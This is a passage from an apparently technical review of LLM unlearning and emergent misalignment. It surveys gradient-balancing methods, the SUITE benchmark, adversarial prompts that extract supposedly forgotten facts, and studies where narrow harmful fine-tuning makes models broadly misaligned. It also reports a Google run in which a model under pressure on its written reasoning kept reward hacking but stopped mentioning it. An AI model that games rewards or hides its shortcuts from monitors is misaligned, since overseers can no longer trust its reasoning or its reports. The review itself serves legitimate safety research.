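In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for conflict between the two terms within a single training step. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. A direction in the combined gradient can be weak either because neither term has much effect there or because the two terms have large effects that cancel.

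Let a and b be the lengths of the two terms' contributions in one direction. Bai and colleagues prove that if that direction's singular value is at most ρ(a + b), with ρ below about 0.71, the cosine similarity of the contributions is at most 2ρ² − 1. If the singular value is a tenth of a + b, the similarity is at most −0.98, so the contributions almost exactly oppose each other. When they oppose each other strongly enough, any small step along that direction that improves one loss worsens the other.

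The proposed remedy is to drop the weakest directions from each step. Bai and colleagues added it to the best existing methods on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B. Across six settings, the average of the utility and forgetting scores rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in one setting it fell from 0.8391 to 0.8342. These gains are too small to show that the weak directions cause much of the damage.

### Damage to refusals

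Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, trained small models to memorize 64 secret codes and then to refuse prompts about the projects linked to those codes. Unlearning was supposed to remove the codes and leave the refusals intact. Gradient ascent on the codes made them harder to extract, but it also weakened refusals on test prompts that were not in the training data.

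The refusal score compares the log-probabilities of refusing and complying. It is 0 for the model before unlearning and 1 for a model that had the same refusal training but never learned the codes. Five runs on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged −43, which means that the margin in favor of refusing fell by 43 times the gap between these two reference models. That gap may be small, and the score does not count how many requests the model answered. NPO, the gentler suppress term, averaged −1.3, so it did far less harm.

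The objective in the gradient ascent runs already included preserve terms for general skills and for safety, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 against 1 for forgetting. Sweeney explains the direction of the damage, though not its size, by expanding the refusal loss L for a step d:

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L · d + ½ dᵀH d

H is the curvature matrix of the refusal loss. Refusal training has just brought that loss close to a minimum, so its gradient is nearly zero and the first-order term shows almost no conflict. The second-order term still raises the loss if the step follows a direction of high curvature. The inner product can therefore be near zero even when the step damages the behaviors that training has established well.

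Older evidence suggests that refusals share parts of the network with ordinary helpfulness. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to be safer or more helpful. They then identified the neurons (single units in the feedforward layers) whose activity had changed most. About 15,000 neurons were among the most changed under both kinds of training.

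Chen and colleagues then copied the activity of these shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one while it wrote its answers. All three safe models became more helpful and less safe, and copying from safe to helpful had the reverse effect. So the two goals require different activity from the same neurons. Chen and colleagues trained the models only by rescaling neuron activity, so the overlap might differ after ordinary fine-tuning.

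### Removing the conflicting part of a step

Gradient projection changes the suppress gradient only when it conflicts with the preserve gradient. Wang and colleagues look for the gradient closest to g_s whose inner product with g_p is not negative. When the two conflict, the answer is

g̃ = g_s − (g_s · g_p / |g_p|²) g_p

In the two-weight example, projection gives (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), the same step as λ = 1. Projection amounts to using, at every step, the smallest λ that does no first-order harm to the retain set.

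The guarantee assumes that the loss is close to linear over the length of a step. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that a projected step still changes the preserve loss by about ½η² g̃ᵀH g̃, where H is now the curvature matrix of the preserve loss. If the curvature is 2 in every direction, the step (2, 2) raises the loss by 0.08. Halving the learning rate cuts this to 0.02 per step, but training then takes about twice as many steps.

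Projection also needs a good estimate of g_p. Small batches give noisy estimates, so Wang and colleagues use a moving average over recent batches. Even a perfect estimate is an average over the retain set, so a step that leaves the average loss unchanged can still raise the loss on some examples.

Xiao and colleagues tested projection applied separately to each module of the network, along with a stricter rule of their own, SAGO. For each weight, SAGO uses the suppress gradient if the two gradients have the same sign and the preserve gradient if they do not. The step never opposes the preserve gradient, but it may fail to suppress the behavior. In the two-weight example, SAGO gives (−1, 1), which raises the suppress loss by 0.2.

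Both rules preserved much of the model's general knowledge. On the hazardous biology task, GradDiff alone reduced the MMLU score to chance level. Adding projection raised it to 53.0% and adding SAGO raised it to 54.1%, within 7 points of the original model. Scores on the hazardous material stayed close to chance.

The model lost much more of its knowledge close to the target. On RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting well-known people, the original model scored 85.1 on neighboring facts. After unlearning with GradDiff alone, it scored 15.5, compared with 18.8 when projection was added and 32.1 with SAGO. The best combination, SAGO with a bounded method related to NPO, scored 56.9, about a third below the original.

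Projection can also protect earlier forgetting. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) deals with removal requests that arrive one after another, when the developer no longer has the earlier forget sets. Its method stores the directions those sets used inside the network and projects each new step away from them.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Adaptive weighting recalculates λ during training. The method in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) divides each gradient by its length before adding them, which amounts to λ = |g_s| / |g_p|. In the two-weight example, λ is 2.24, inside the useful range from 1 to 5. Unless the gradients are exactly parallel or opposed, a small enough step improves both losses. The paper also gives an explicit limit on the learning rate, but this result requires positive curvature along the step, which,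 according to the paper, may not hold in deep learning.

Peleg and colleagues use a version that needs less compute in JensUn++, their successor to JensUn. It measures the gradients with respect to the logits and rescales the suppress term to match the preserve term. Without this balancing, the model did not forget the facts at the usual learning rate. It did forget them at a learning rate about 13 times as high, with a retain score of 49.8, compared with 50.5 with balancing.

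After the full JensUn++ method was applied to four topics in turn on Llama, 3% of the target facts remained and the retain score had fallen from 53.2 to 51.6. The score fell further, from 44.0 to 38.7, on the facts closest to the targets. JensUn++ also changes the refusals and pairs similar forget and retain questions, so balancing explains only part of its success.

Constrained optimization replaces the fixed λ with a limit on damage. The developer minimizes the suppress loss on the condition that the preserve loss stays below a chosen tolerance ε. The corresponding objective is

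L_suppress + λ(L_preserve − ε)

and training raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) uses this approach in a method called PDU. Its guarantee that the adjustable penalty solves the original problem rests on convexity, which rules out misleading local minima. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to training.

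*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) minimizes the preserve loss and treats forgetting as a constraint, with four conditions that each forget example must meet. Each condition on each example has its own multiplier, which sets how strongly training enforces it, so a TOFU task with 400 forget examples needs 1,600 multipliers. A small network predicts them from the model's internal representation of each example. This lets training apply different amounts of pressure to facts that are easy to forget and facts that are hard to forget.

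In Peleg and colleagues' tests on Llama, PDU had the highest retain score after unlearning four topics, 51.8, but left 33% of the target facts known. About 80% of the model's answers to questions about the forgotten topics were gibberish. On Qwen3.5-9B, raising the learning rate by a third cut the share of known Challenger facts from 64% to 4%, so PDU still needed careful tuning even though its multiplier adjusts itself.

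## Where the unwanted behavior begins and ends

Training can balance the suppress and preserve terms well and still produce the wrong model, because both terms depend entirely on examples. The examples have to show what the target behavior is and where it ends.

### Two kinds of generalization

Peleg and colleagues describe an asymmetric generalization problem. Forgetting has to generalize "intensively", to every question about a fixed list of facts, while retention has to generalize "extensively", to everything outside the list. Because the list does not grow, a developer can make steady progress on forgetting by writing more paraphrases of the questions. Adding questions about what the model should retain also helps, but they always leave out nearly all of it.

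The forget set also depends on the retain set for its meaning. It shows what to drop but not where to stop. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the Challenger disaster using only questions like "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" Several unwanted rules fit those examples equally well:

| Rule that fits the examples | Error | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
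| Fail whenever the word "Challenger" appears | Over-suppression | How deep is Challenger Deep, in the Pacific? |
| Fail whenever a question asks for a number of seconds | Over-suppression | How many seconds did Usain Bolt need to run 100 meters? |
| Fail on everything about the shuttle Challenger | Over-suppression | In what year did the shuttle first fly? |
| Withhold details only if the question names Challenger | Under-suppression | How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? |
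| Withhold the detail, but still connect it to the event | Under-suppression | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? |

The suppress term does not favor the rule the developer intended. Retain questions like the first three in the right-hand column count against rules that are too broad, and forget questions like the last two count against rules that are too narrow.

### The SUITE benchmark

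Peleg and colleagues built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to supply all these kinds of questions for both training and testing. One of its four topics, the Challenger disaster, is hard to isolate because it belongs to the wider history of the space program. Another, the Salem witch trials, is fairly self-contained. The other two are Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, where the model should forget sensitive details but still know who the person is.

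Each topic has 25 target facts, and each fact has direct, reverse, and indirect questions. Direct questions ask for the detail, and reverse questions ask for the topic. Indirect questions leave out the topic's name, so the model has to work out which event they refer to. The training set contains direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones, so the indirect questions test whether forgetting has spread beyond the trained forms.

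Every question has 15 variants, made up of ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the training variants and a different one wrote the test variants, so that writing style would not identify the forget questions. The standard is strict because a fact counts as known if even one answer reveals it. If each of 45 questions had an independent 1% chance of revealing a fact, the fact would count as known 36% of the time.

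SUITE sorts its retain questions, which the model should still answer, into 16 tiers by how close they are in meaning to the target. The closest tier covers the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster. More distant tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, then other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test. Three more groups cover general knowledge, questions with the same sentence pattern as a forget question, and questions that share a word with the target, such as the one about Challenger Deep.

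Unlearning should keep the retain score close to the original model's. For Llama-3.2-3B, the original score is only 51.1, because the model is small and many of the questions are obscure.

### What a simpler test misses

To see how much the extra questions matter, Peleg and colleagues also made a smaller dataset in the style of LKF, an older benchmark from the work on JensUn. It has only direct forget questions, and its retain questions vary only in meaning. The older style also tests retention on the same questions used in training. They trained Llama on this smaller set and then ran both tests. All figures are percentages:

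| Method | Facts known, direct questions | Facts known, direct or indirect | Facts known, reverse questions | Retain questions seen in training | New questions on the same topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 |
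| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 |

After NPO, PDU and RMU, reverse questions could still recover almost every fact. For RMU, indirect questions alone raised the share of known facts from 4% to 80%. The older test doesn't detect this because it uses only the first and fourth columns of numbers, where every method looks successful.

The retain scores mislead in a different way. NPO's preserve term trains on the answers in the retain set, and the score on those questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. The score on new questions about the same topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The model had memorized the retain set while losing the knowledge it was supposed to represent, so a developer who tested only on the training questions would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model.

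The damage spread to questions that resembled the forget questions in sentence pattern, wording or subject. With GradDiff, accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on questions with the same sentence pattern as a forget question, and from 70% to 42% on questions that shared a word with the target. On facts about the shuttle itself, accuracy fell from 44% to zero with GradDiff, JensUn, RMU and JensUn++. The smaller dataset had no examples of shuttle facts that the model should keep, so even the best method removed them along with facts about the disaster. RMU disrupted answers to every question with a capitalized "Challenger" but not to questions with the lowercase word "challenger".

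### What better examples change

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on the full SUITE training set. The shares of known facts now cover all three types of question:

| Method | Facts known after LKF-style training | Facts known after SUITE training | Retain score after LKF-style training | Retain score after SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8 | 45.2 |
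| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1 | 50.5 |

GradDiff forgot more, yet the drop in its retain score shrank from 27.3 points to 5.9. JensUn++ removed all 25 facts with a drop of 0.6 points. Under a simple trade-off between suppression and preservation, more forgetting would have meant a larger drop. In this setting, much of the apparent trade-off came from examples that did not make clear what to forget and what to keep.

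Peleg and colleagues conclude that training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. Their results support this more clearly for GradDiff than for the other methods. With the better data, NPO made the model forget far more, but its retain score did not improve. RMU, which alters the network's internal activations instead of training it toward particular answers, still left 96% of the facts recoverable through reverse questions, even though SUITE's training set includes such questions. Raising RMU's learning rate tenfold cut the share of facts the model still knew to 76%, but its MMLU score fell to 23.5%, no better than guessing.

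The choice of method matters less when the examples are good. Switching from GradDiff to JensUn++ adds 23.3 points to the retain score with the LKF-style data, but only 5.3 with SUITE.

The Challenger results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Peleg and colleagues chose the learning rates and loss weights on this topic. The other three topics are a fairer test. After JensUn++ removed all four in turn from Llama, no facts remained from the first three topics, but 12% remained from the last, the Spears conservatorship. On Ministral-3-3B, a model from the French company Mistral, the share of known facts fell from 88% to 3% and the retain score fell from 53.1 to 50.1. Accuracy on the facts closest to the targets fell from 38.7% to 29.3%, so those facts were still the hardest to preserve.

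SUITE also works only if a developer can write down the 25 facts and then several hundred questions about the topics around them. That is feasible for a historical event or a person's medical details, but much harder for a field such as hazardous biology or a tendency such as giving dangerous advice, because nobody can list everything the target includes. Refusal training runs into the same difficulty with over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

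### How JensUn++ uses the examples

JensUn++ pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format. For example, it pairs the question about Usain Bolt's time with the one about how many seconds the Challenger flew. Both ask for a number of seconds after a starting event and differ only in subject matter, so a rule based on the wording would get one of them wrong. Peleg and colleagues used pairing for every method in the comparison, and it improved the others too, so it does not explain JensUn++'s lead.

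A list of questions doesn't cover one form of the target behavior, which is continuing an answer that has already begun. A second technique addresses this by training the model to break off partway through an answer as well as to decline at the start. In half of the training cases, the refusal starts immediately. The rest begin with some of the correct answer and then switch to the refusal, usually after only a few tokens.

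To create the refusal, Peleg and colleagues took what each model already said when asked about things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day, and added "Unfortunately" to the start. After unlearning four topics, Llama gave no gibberish answers to forget questions with JensUn++, compared with 77% with JensUn and 84% with GradDiff. A gibberish answer hides the fact, but it also makes it obvious that something is missing and can contain invented claims. When asked about Spears, the GradDiff model produced false allegations of child abuse.

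### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a perfect set of examples can contain incompatible requirements. Suppose a model must forget which company employs a certain person but remember the address of that person's office and the name of the company at that address. Anyone can work out the employer by asking for those two facts, and a model that reasons well can combine them itself. The developer must either remove one of the two facts, which is over-suppression, or accept that the employer can still be inferred.

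Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested whether a fact that a model appears to have forgotten can still be inferred from related facts it holds. Using real encyclopedic datasets, they gathered these related facts and had a judge model assess whether the target fact followed from them. The target fact could often be recovered this way. Facts in which the model had little confidence also contributed, so a test that counts only high-confidence facts underestimates what is left.

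SUITE's indirect questions cover part of this problem, since answering them takes more than one step of reasoning. But they test whether a given model answers, whereas Wei and colleagues ask whether the answer follows from what the model still knows. A model can fail to answer these questions and still know facts that imply the answer. No choice of loss or training examples resolves this conflict, because it comes from the developer's request to remove the answer and keep those facts.

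### High forget scores beside high leakage

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found a large gap between a standard score and what a model reveals under pressure. It used Llama-3.2-3B and TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. TOFU's main measure of forgetting, called forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test. The test compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors, using the probabilities each model gives to right and wrong answers. A p-value near 1 means the test found almost no difference between the two models. Several fine-tuning methods scored above 0.91.

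The researchers then tried eight groups of prompts designed to recover the information. A judge model scored each response for leakage, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. The original model leaked in 87.5% of its responses. The models with near-perfect forget quality still leaked in 72.8% to 84.3%, so unlearning lowered the rate by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points.

The leak rate depended on how the model was asked. According to *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, the most effective group of prompts produced leaks 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice questions produced them 45% to 70% of the time. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts (about 3%) produced leaks. The model had learned about the invented authors from English text and may never have been able to answer well in the other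 languages, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that forgetting worked better in them.

The leakage rates may overstate how much the unlearned models retained. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that facts were recovered in up to 84.3% of tests, but a threshold of 0.2 probably counts some partial answers too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests feed the model new information, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer comes from old knowledge or from the test itself. A model never trained on the authors would be the best baseline, since any leaks it produced would come from guesses or from hints in the prompt. Still, the unlearned models scored close to the original under the same prompts and threshold, which is strong evidence that forget quality is a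 poor indicator of resistance to determined questioning.

Peleg and colleagues also tried adversarial questions, including role-playing prompts and questions in French and Spanish, none of which appeared in training. Across five methods and three models, these questions raised the share of known facts by at most two percentage points over ordinary test questions. For NPO on Llama, the share was 29% for both kinds of question. By contrast, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* tested NPO on the same Llama model and found leaks in at least 72.8% of responses.

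SUITE's more varied training questions may explain part of the difference. But the two studies also used different facts and prompts, and one counted facts while the other counted responses. SUITE's ordinary test is also strict, which leaves less to uncover with adversarial questions. Separating these causes would require testing models trained on each kind of data with the same prompts.

### When training removes only the visible sign

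A developer can also target the wrong thing, so that training suppresses a sign of the behavior but not the behavior itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a training program then scores the result. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google estimated the effect of training on the written reasoning by analyzing a small training run that had put direct pressure on it.

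A model under such pressure can give up shortcuts or merely stop mentioning them. Over the run, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone judging by the written reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in the wording therefore greatly overstates any drop in the behavior.

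The run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. It does not show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which can become more common during this kind of training anyway.

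## Why broad changes are easier to learn than narrow ones

The training questions about the Challenger disaster are consistent with several rules, some much broader than the one the developer wants. Narrow fine-tuning has the same ambiguity, and researchers have used it to measure which rule a model tends to learn. When they train a model on harmful examples from a single domain, a broad change in behavior often fits the examples better than a change limited to that domain, and it takes a smaller change in the weights.

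### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. Training on secure code with the same requests did not cause broad misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose matters because it gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing flawed code.

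### A model that gives bad advice only about medicine

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training on examples of one narrow behavior changes a model's behavior broadly. They had GPT-4o write ordinary medical questions with subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 6,000 of these pairs. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of new medical questions. About 40% of its answers to eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were also misaligned.

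Adding good advice about other subjects did not produce a usable narrow model, even though giving bad advice everywhere no longer fit the data. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the examples. It disappeared when the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model barely learned the medical task.

A KL penalty worked much better. Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each medical example as a closely parallel one in another domain, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer. During training, they penalized any change from the original model's probabilities on these examples, which served as a retain set.

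| Training data and loss | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore learn the narrow behavior fully, but ordinary training doesn't produce this result. Training many times on a handful of examples also produced narrow models, but they gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

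### Comparing the broad and narrow solutions

To find out why, Soligo and colleagues trained three pairs of broad and narrow solutions. One pair used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Another used a very small LoRA adapter, and the third used a larger one. All six solutions acted on the same middle layer of the network.

The first comparison is of efficiency, or how much a change of a given size lowers the loss. Soligo and colleagues scaled each learned change by a range of factors, keeping its direction fixed, and measured the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even then, their loss was higher than the broad solutions' lowest loss. Fine-tuning starts from no change and moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it is likely to find the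 broad solution first.

The second comparison tests robustness to noise. If x is the learned change and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

When x and y have the same length, the formula rotates the change without altering its length. With ε = 0.1, the rotation is about 6 degrees. The loss rose more for the narrow solution in all three pairs and at every noise level. This means the loss curves more sharply around the narrow solution, so the weights have to be set more precisely.

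Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to the broad solution. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. To keep it narrow, the penalty therefore has to stay in place throughout training on the harmful examples.

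A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behavior. The broad solutions moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original as the narrow ones did, on both medical and general questions. For weight changes of the same norm, they also changed predictions of ordinary pretraining text more. A developer who limits only the size of the weight change may therefore favor the broad solution.

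In seminar slides on the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not used the measures to predict how a new model will generalize. Some independent evidence is consistent with their findings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for learning schedules that would lead training to a less harmful solution. They report 29 schedules for one model and one domain, none of which gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

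### A weak penalty can hide the broad solution

Ordinary tests can miss that a KL penalty is too weak. Some of the models that Soligo and colleagues trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had learned the broad direction, but the penalty had kept it too small to affect their answers. The comparisons above include only models trained with a stronger penalty, which did not become broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change.

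Two different models can thus both score 0% on general questions. An easy way to tell them apart is to test a copy with the learned change scaled up, at least when the developer has the original weights and the learned change separately, as with a LoRA adapter.

### The imperfect gate

Surprisingly, a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the medical examples better than one that gives bad advice only about medicine. Turner, a co-author of the study, conjectures that this is because the narrow model needs an "if medical" gate, an internal test that turns the bad advice on for medical questions and leaves it off otherwise. If the gate sometimes misses a medical question, the model gives a good answer where the training data has a bad one, which sharply increases the cross-entropy loss.

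Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose the gate fires on 95% of medical questions. When it fires, the narrow model gives the target token a probability of 0.9, and when it fails, only 0.001. The mean loss is

0.95 × (−log 0.9) + 0.05 × (−log 0.001) = 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45

An ungated model that always gives the target a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −log 0.8 = 0.22. The narrow model gives the target a higher average probability (0.86), but its loss is twice as high, and most of that loss comes from the 5% of questions where the gate didn't fire. With these numbers, the gate would have to fire on more than 98% of medical questions for the narrow model to have the lower loss.

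The result depends on how much a miss adds to the loss. If the target kept a probability of 0.1 when the gate failed, both models would have a loss of about 0.22. Turner argues that misses add a lot to the loss here because a well-behaved chat model initially assigns very little probability to harmful answers.

A good objection to this is that language models recognize medical questions easily, so a gate that fires whenever there is any doubt would miss very few of them. It might also fire on questions about diet or exercise, but that would not lead a model to praise Nazis. One possible reply is that the explanation only requires the gate to be poor early in training. The ungated solution has fewer parts to get right, so it can lower the loss while the gate is still forming.

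An imperfect gate may contribute to the preference for broad solutions, but the mixing experiment shows that it can't be the whole explanation. Soligo and colleagues saw broad misalignment even when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. Each of those examples should penalize an ungated model, so the gate argument alone suggests that training would favor a narrow one.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes a related cause. A small LoRA adapter may be too small to learn a new skill, so training strengthens a personality the model already has. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate adapter sizes, because tiny adapters learn nothing and large ones can learn the task itself. Cundy tested 18 adapter sizes, from rank 2 to rank 512, and found a peak near rank 50. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because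 only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two questions accounted for most of the effect, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks.

### Does the model already contain a broad direction?

These explanations work best if the model already has something broad for fine-tuning to strengthen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports signs of this in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model that has learned to continue such stories may already have a compact way to represent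 a malicious character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. It identifies a small set of directions, already present in the model before fine-tuning, that four unrelated domains share. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing them from the weight gradients instead cut it only to 26.6%. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

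In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads through ordinary generalization, which depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training data, rather than through a general evil personality. To test this, they recorded the original model's activations on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge model rate how harmful its answers were.

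Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This is strong evidence that the spread is partly predictable before training. The correlation may be weaker for individual answers, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and correlated averages over groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt could also considerably change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict those changes.

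The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code and a code dataset as advice, keeping the content the same. This lowered the rate of broad misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

Li and colleagues' most damaging result challenges the idea that misaligned models share a single misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets learned nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8, and that removing it made the models behave well again. Li and colleagues found similarly high similarities between directions learned from datasets in the form of advice or chat. Between medical advice and insecure code, however, the average similarity in an Olmo model was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model, misaligned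 answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%.

*An Emergent Mirage* raises a different objection, that the results depend on superficial features of the data. Response length explained much of the quick cure in its experiments and much of the model's apparent resistance to relapse. Further training on bad financial advice did not misalign the cured model until the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. They also saw a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, but in their runs it did not correspond to the misalignment scores.

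This calls for caution about claims that misalignment is quick to cure or that a particular internal event causes it. It does not undermine the basic effect, which *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced. Response length also doesn't obviously explain the difference between Soligo and colleagues' broad and narrow models, because both trained on the same medical answers.

Li and colleagues' findings are also compatible with the main result. Distance from the training data predicts where misaligned answers will appear, while efficiency and robustness help explain why training produces such a broad change. One direction does not account for emergent misalignment in every model and dataset. The shared set of directions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* may still be real, since two models can use the same set in different proportions. For a developer, the safer conclusion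 is that training on one narrow task often favors a broader change, whose extent depends on the task, the format and the model.

### Ways to keep fine-tuning narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the spread during training. Besides the KL penalty, they tried preventive steering, which adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting takes a similar approach with text. The developer adds an instruction to behave badly to every training example, then drops the instruction after training. Interleaving adds harmless examples to the training data, in this case 5%.

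A developer may have a legitimate reason to teach a model a narrow behavior, so a good method should let the model learn that behavior while keeping it from spreading to other domains. The behavior taught in these tests was harmful, and a high score in the trained domain means only that the model learned it. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

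| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
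| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty nearly halved the narrow learning, while Soligo and colleagues' penalty left it intact. This is probably because Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty on the fine-tuning examples, so it directly opposed what the model was being trained to learn, while Soligo and colleagues computed theirs on other subjects, where that training was not supposed to apply. Soligo and colleagues' version needs extra data on those other subjects, and someone has to choose the subjects.

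Preventive steering could also reduce a model's accuracy. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering, accuracy fell to 38%.

Selected interleaving had the best overall results. It mixes in harmless examples to which models trained to be misaligned assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does. It leaves out refusals because including them had made answers less coherent. The developer first has to train some misaligned models and use them to score a large pool of examples, but can then reuse the scores.

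For Kaczér and colleagues, 5% of harmless data was enough, whereas a large majority of good advice was not enough for Soligo and colleagues. The kind of data could explain the difference. Kaczér and colleagues added general instructions, which resemble the general test questions, while Soligo and colleagues added advice on specific subjects. This explanation is a guess, because the models and harmful datasets also differed.

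If it is right, though, interleaving may protect mainly the kinds of prompts it includes. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern when they mixed insecure code with helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as code, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

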